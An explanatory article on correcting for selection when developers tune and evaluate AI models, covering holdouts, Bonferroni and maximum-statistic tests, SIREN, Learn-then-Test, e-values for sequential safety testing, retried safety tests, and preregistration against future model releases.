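Suppose a developer tries 40 hyperparameter settings, trains each with 3 seeds, saves 10 checkpoints of every model, and evaluates each checkpoint with 5 prompts. This makes 40 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 6,000 runs. The paired difference between a run and the baseline has a standard error of 1 point.

| Correction | Comparisons | Gain needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni for every run | 6,000 | 4.3 points |
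| Effective number | 60 | 3.1 points |
| Equally large fresh holdout | 1 | 1.6 points |

An effective number of 60 is about right if all the paired differences correlate at roughly 0.8. The exact value matters little, because doubling or halving it would change the required gain by about 0.2 points, and even Bonferroni's count, which is a hundred times larger, raises the requirement by only 1.2 points. A developer would usually do better to spend a week collecting new items than refining the count.

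The fresh holdout increases power much more. A run with a true gain of 3 points, picked before scoring, would pass about 91% of the time on the fresh holdout, 45% with an effective number of 60, and 10% under Bonferroni's correction.

The developer can also reduce the number of candidates before the search starts. If the claim is about settings, averaging each setting's results over its seeds, checkpoints and prompts makes sense and leaves 40 candidates. Bonferroni's correction then requires a gain of at most 3.0 points. The averages are usually less noisy than single runs, which lowers the required gain further.

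### How wide to draw the search

The 6,000 runs may be one of several sweeps in a project, and the project may be one of many in a laboratory. The table shows what Bonferroni's correction would require at each of these levels, again with a standard error of 1 point.

| Scope | Runs | Gain needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| This sweep | 6,000 | 4.3 points |
| A project with 10 such sweeps | 60,000 | 4.8 points |
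| A laboratory with 100 such projects | 6,000,000 | 5.6 points |

No statistical argument settles which row is right. By convention, physicists correct for the range the analyst searched. Grosso and colleagues defend this choice because the range is well defined and others can reproduce the calculation. If the report states that range, a more sceptical reader can correct for a wider one.

A borderline run can reasonably be counted as part of the search if the developer would have reported a high score from it. Before the Higgs discovery, an earlier collider had excluded masses below 114.4 GeV at 95% confidence. Leaving those masses out of the search would have reduced the trials factor. Grosso and colleagues prefer to include them, because most physicists would still have wanted to claim a discovery if a strong signal had appeared there. By the same reasoning, an earlier, abandoned sweep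 on the same items belongs to the search if its best run could have become the headline result. A quick check that the code runs does not belong unless its scores guided later choices.

A fresh holdout makes the question less pressing, since the required gain stays at 1.6 points however many runs came before. But the number of final tests across the laboratory still matters. If its 1,000 sweeps each end in one test at the 5% level, and none found a real improvement, about 50 will still pass.

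### Choosing among the corrections

| What the developer has | Correction |
|---|---|
| Fresh items | Ordinary test of the selected system |
| Item results for a list of runs fixed in advance | Maximum-statistic test |
| Only total scores for such a list | Bonferroni for all the runs |
| Runs chosen in the light of earlier scores, no fresh items | Davies's bound for a smooth, fixed range, or a bound on the possible histories |

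The methods in the last row are often too loose to be useful, so adaptive tuning is the strongest reason to set items aside as a holdout at the start. The developer should freeze the selected system before looking at the holdout. Testing three finalists on it instead of one raises the required gain from 1.6 to 2.1 points. Tuning again after a disappointing result turns the holdout into another tuning set, unless the developer uses a method like the reusable holdout.

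Even a score on fresh data can be inflated if the developer publishes it only when it passes. Reporting the result of every final test avoids this.

### Correcting the winner's score

A holdout also gives an unbiased estimate of the selected system's accuracy, which a corrected p-value does not provide. If no fresh items are available, the developer can instead estimate how much the search inflates the selected system's score.

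Nested cross-validation divides the items into, say, five parts. The developer sets one part aside, runs the whole search on the other four, and scores the winner on the part set aside. The developer repeats this for each part and averages the five scores. The developer has to rerun an adaptive search each time, which in the example would mean up to 30,000 runs. If the 6,000 runs were fixed in advance and trained on separate data, the developer can reuse the stored marks and repeat only the choice of winner, which takes seconds.

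Bootstrap bias correction uses the same stored marks. The developer draws 1,000 items with replacement, finds the run with the highest score on them, and scores that run on the items the draw missed, typically about 37% of the set. The corrected score is the average over many draws. Unlike the leaderboard adjustment of Xu and colleagues, this method never scores a winner on the items used to select it.

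Both methods choose each winner with less information than the real search had, so they tend to underestimate accuracy slightly. They also estimate the procedure's average accuracy, not the accuracy of the system the developer will deploy.

### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN for reporting results after a search over prompts or programs. It treats the finished search as fixed and works with a shortlist of its candidates:

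1. Freeze the shortlist, and take a pool of evaluation items that the search didn't use.
2. Divide the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score the candidates on the scoring half, and give each a weight proportional to e^(score/τ). The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidates.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the held-out half, using those weights.
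5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights describe a rule that deploys one candidate at random, with better candidates more likely to be picked. SIREN estimates that rule's expected score on new items and uses a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap to compute the confidence interval. The bootstrap accounts for each item's effect on both the held-out scores and the weights. In simulations, 95% intervals that left out the effect on the weights contained the true value as little as 91.7% of the time.

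In a simulation with 500 items and 50 equally good candidates, the winner's score was 4.29 points too high on average, and its ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 49.3% of the time. SIREN addresses this problem, and its interval contained the true score 94.4% of the time.

The main experiments tested 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. The two subjects, 11 models, two tuning methods and four budgets gave 176 cases. The table shows average errors in points, first against SIREN's target and then against a target matched to how each method chooses.

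| Method | Error against SIREN's target | Error against its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on all the items | 1.85 | 0.22 |
| Winner from one half, scored on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

SIREN's large advantage in the middle column comes mostly from the methods estimating different things. The main experiments set τ to 1 and measured scores as fractions. A candidate scoring 35% therefore gets only about 5% more weight than one scoring 30%, so the rule picks almost at random from the shortlist. The best candidate's score will exceed the rule's expected score even if that score is perfectly accurate. Zhang and colleagues found winners' scores 1 to 3 points too high, and much of that gap comes from this difference in what is estimated.

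The last column treats the observed items as the whole population of questions, so it can't show how far the winner's score exceeds its accuracy on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation on the law questions, repeating the complete search 20 times. The selected prompts averaged 32.4% on items outside the search, close to SIREN's average estimate of 32.7%. But in a separate experiment with repeated searches, the interval for the difference between SIREN's target and the usual target ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, so the two targets could still differ by more than a point.

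SIREN is most useful for comparing several systems or tuning budgets at once, since one bootstrap covers them all. For a single selected system, it is simpler to test the system directly on the pool that SIREN requires, because that pool is already a fresh holdout.

### Choosing settings that meet a requirement

Sometimes a developer needs a system that is good enough, such as the cheapest one with an error rate below 30%. Learn-then-Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into a multiple-testing problem. Farzaneh (2025), in *From Tuning to Guarantees*, describes the steps:

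1. Collect candidate settings by any search method.
2. For each candidate, take as the null hypothesis that its true error rate is above the limit α.
3. Calculate a p-value from n held-out items.
4. Accept the candidates that pass a test controlling the family-wise error rate at δ.

The p-value is 1 if the observed error rate is above α. Otherwise it is:

p = exp(−2n × (α − observed error rate)²)

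The chance that the accepted list contains a candidate above the limit is then at most δ. The developer can pick any candidate from the list for any reason, such as cost or speed, without further correction.

Suppose there are 200 candidates, 1,000 held-out items, an error limit of 30% and a δ of 5%. With the Bonferroni correction, a candidate needs an observed accuracy of at least 76.4%. The formula is cautious because it works for any loss between 0 and 1. If each item is simply marked right or wrong, a binomial test would require only about 75%.

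Fixed-sequence testing can lower the required accuracy further. The developer ranks the candidates in advance, perhaps by their scores on the tuning items, then tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. Each test uses the full 5% level, so a candidate needs an accuracy of 73.9% by the same formula. The chance of accepting any unreliable candidate is still at most 5%, because the procedure would first have to accept the highest-ranked unreliable one. However, if the top-ranked candidate fails, the procedure accepts nothing.

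Learn-then-Test guarantees that a requirement holds, but it doesn't correct the accepted candidates' scores. If the developer picks the candidate with the highest held-out score, that score is still inflated by selection.

### Safety tests retried until they pass

Retrying a failed safety test is also a form of selection. Suppose a policy allows a system to fail at most 10 of 500 test items (2%). A system with a true failure rate of 3% should fail about 15, but it will pass the test by luck about 12% of the time. In ten independent tries, it has about a 70% chance of passing at least once.

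The tries are independent if each uses new items. If a system's answers are nearly fixed, repeating the same 500 items gives it much less chance of a lucky high score than using new items each time. But if the developer looks at the failures and patches those particular cases, the next result is little evidence of how the system performs on other items.

Part of the problem is that the rule favors the system when the data are inconclusive. Learn-then-Test would instead assume the failure rate is at least 2% until the data show otherwise. At the 5% level, a system could pass with at most 4 failures in 500. A system with a true failure rate of 3% would pass less than one time in 1,000. If the policy allowed ten tries, Bonferroni's correction would lower the maximum to 2 failures.

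The 4-failure test is so strict that a system with a true failure rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass only about 44% of the time. The remedy is to test more items rather than lower the standard. With 2,000 items, the test would allow up to 29 failures, and the same system would pass about 98% of the time.

If the system hasn't changed between tries, the developer should pool the results. Ten tries make one test with 5,000 items, and a system with a true rate of 3% has almost no chance of showing a rate of 2% or less across all of them. If the developer has changed the system, the new version needs its own test on fresh items, and the report should list the earlier attempts.

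### Stopping whenever the evidence is sufficient

A developer may also keep adding items to one test set until the result looks good. If there is no real effect and the developer runs a two-sided 5% significance test after each of five equal batches, at least one of them will be significant about 14% of the time. Grosso and colleagues call the physics version of this problem "look-elsewhen". Clinical researchers handle the problem by scheduling a few interim analyses in advance, with stricter thresholds.

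E-values let a developer test results at any time without planning the checks in advance. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, its chance of reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%. The same limit applies to the chance that a running product of e-values from successive items ever reaches 20, however often the developer checks.

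For the 2% safety limit, the developer can start at 1 and compare a failure rate of 1% with the limit:

- After each item that the system passes, multiply by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01.
- After each failure, multiply by 0.01/0.02, or 0.5.

The system passes the test when the product reaches 20. If there are no failures, this takes 296 items, and each failure adds about 69. A system with a true failure rate of 1% needs about 960 items on average. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of ever passing is less than 1 in 1,000.

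This corrects for repeated looks but not for choosing among many systems. If a developer tests ten versions and will release any that passes, each version's product must reach 200 to keep the 5% guarantee. The developer can instead average the ten e-values, using weights fixed in advance. The average is also an e-value, however correlated the versions' results are, but an average of 20 shows only that at least one version meets the limit.

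Farzaneh describes an adaptive version of Learn-then-Test that keeps one running product for each setting. After each round, the developer can choose which settings to test next, or stop, without losing the family-wise guarantee. Farzaneh uses it, for example, to find the shortest prompt that meets an accuracy target. Grosso and colleagues see little reason to replace p-values when the developer will analyse a fixed evaluation set only once.

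### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration means publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data. It offers little protection when researchers can run the analysis privately first, as they usually can with a released language model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to a model that nobody can run yet. A researcher uses current models to settle the prompts and analysis, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the analysis on the first qualifying release.

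Thomas and colleagues tried this on two tasks with no true effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the later day half the time. The researchers ran 11 configurations on up to 20 models. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered the experiment itself, and 6 of 7 false effects disappeared on the next model.

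Chance could explain why 73% of false effects in the diary result disappeared on the next model, without any special difference between models. About 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold for a false effect, so if crossing it were pure luck, about 76% of false effects would disappear on the next model. The threshold was also lenient, because the later day had to win only 53% of the time, whereas a one-sided 5% test on 100 diaries would require 59%. The protocol therefore works much like a fresh holdout, and a strict test is still necessary at the end.

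A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next model. In simulations with real effects, moving to the next model caused no detectable loss of power compared with repeating the measurement on the same model.

The study concerns models that researchers use as measuring instruments. Its protocol also suits a claim that a prompting method or agent design helps models in general, but a developer can't confirm a claim about one particular model by testing its successor. For a claim about a fixed model, the developer can instead register the system now and test it on questions that nobody has written yet, such as next year's competition problems.

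### What the corrections cost

If the developer in the 6,000-run example holds out half of the existing items instead of collecting new ones, the standard error on each half rises to 1.41 points, and the selected system needs a gain of 2.3 points on the held-out half. A correction for about five independent comparisons would require the same gain on the full set. Splitting therefore requires a smaller gain if the effective number is above five, as it will be in most large sweeps. However, it makes the choice of system less reliable, because the developer has only half the items to choose with.

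When training and validation examples must come from the same data, each set is smaller, but a better search can make up for some of that. Nagler and colleagues found that validating each setting on one newly drawn split was often competitive with 5-fold cross-validation, which takes about five times as much training.

Test items also stop being fresh once a developer acts on their results, so a team that releases a model every month needs a steady supply of new ones. Hard questions with reliable answers are expensive to write, so it makes sense to save them for final decisions and accept a rougher correction for everyday tuning. Grosso and colleagues recommend a similar division for physics, with a lower threshold for screening and a strict test on new data before anyone claims a discovery.

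The hardest problem to avoid may be disclosure. A company may not want to publish a full log, because competitors could see which ideas failed. But readers can judge a claim from the number of runs, the rule for choosing them and the global p-value, which reveal little about the methods. An outside auditor can check the log in confidence, and the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the final test to show that nobody edited it later. None of this helps if a team leaves runs out of the log. A fresh holdout has the further advantage that its result stays valid even then.

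### A reporting template

The entries below are invented for a version of the 6,000-run sweep. The row on invalid answers follows the preregistration form of Thomas and colleagues, who ask researchers to set such rules in advance. If earlier scores guided the search, researchers should report that, and should include the global p-value only if the correction accounts for adaptive tuning.

| Field | Example |
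|---|---|
| Claim | The selected model is more accurate than the current one on questions of this kind |
| Scope of the search | One sweep of 40 settings × 3 seeds × 10 checkpoints × 5 prompts, with no earlier use of these items |
| Runs | 6,000 planned and completed, all with item results |
| Choice of runs | Fixed before any scoring |
| Tuning items | 1,000 unrelated questions |
| Invalid answers | One retry, then marked wrong |
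| Result on the tuning items | Gain of 3.4 points, local p-value 0.0003, global p-value 0.03 by the maximum-statistic test |
| Result on fresh items | Gain of 2.1 points on 1,000 new questions, 95% interval 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Final tests so far | One, reported here |
| Not tested | Whether retraining with new seeds gives the same gain |
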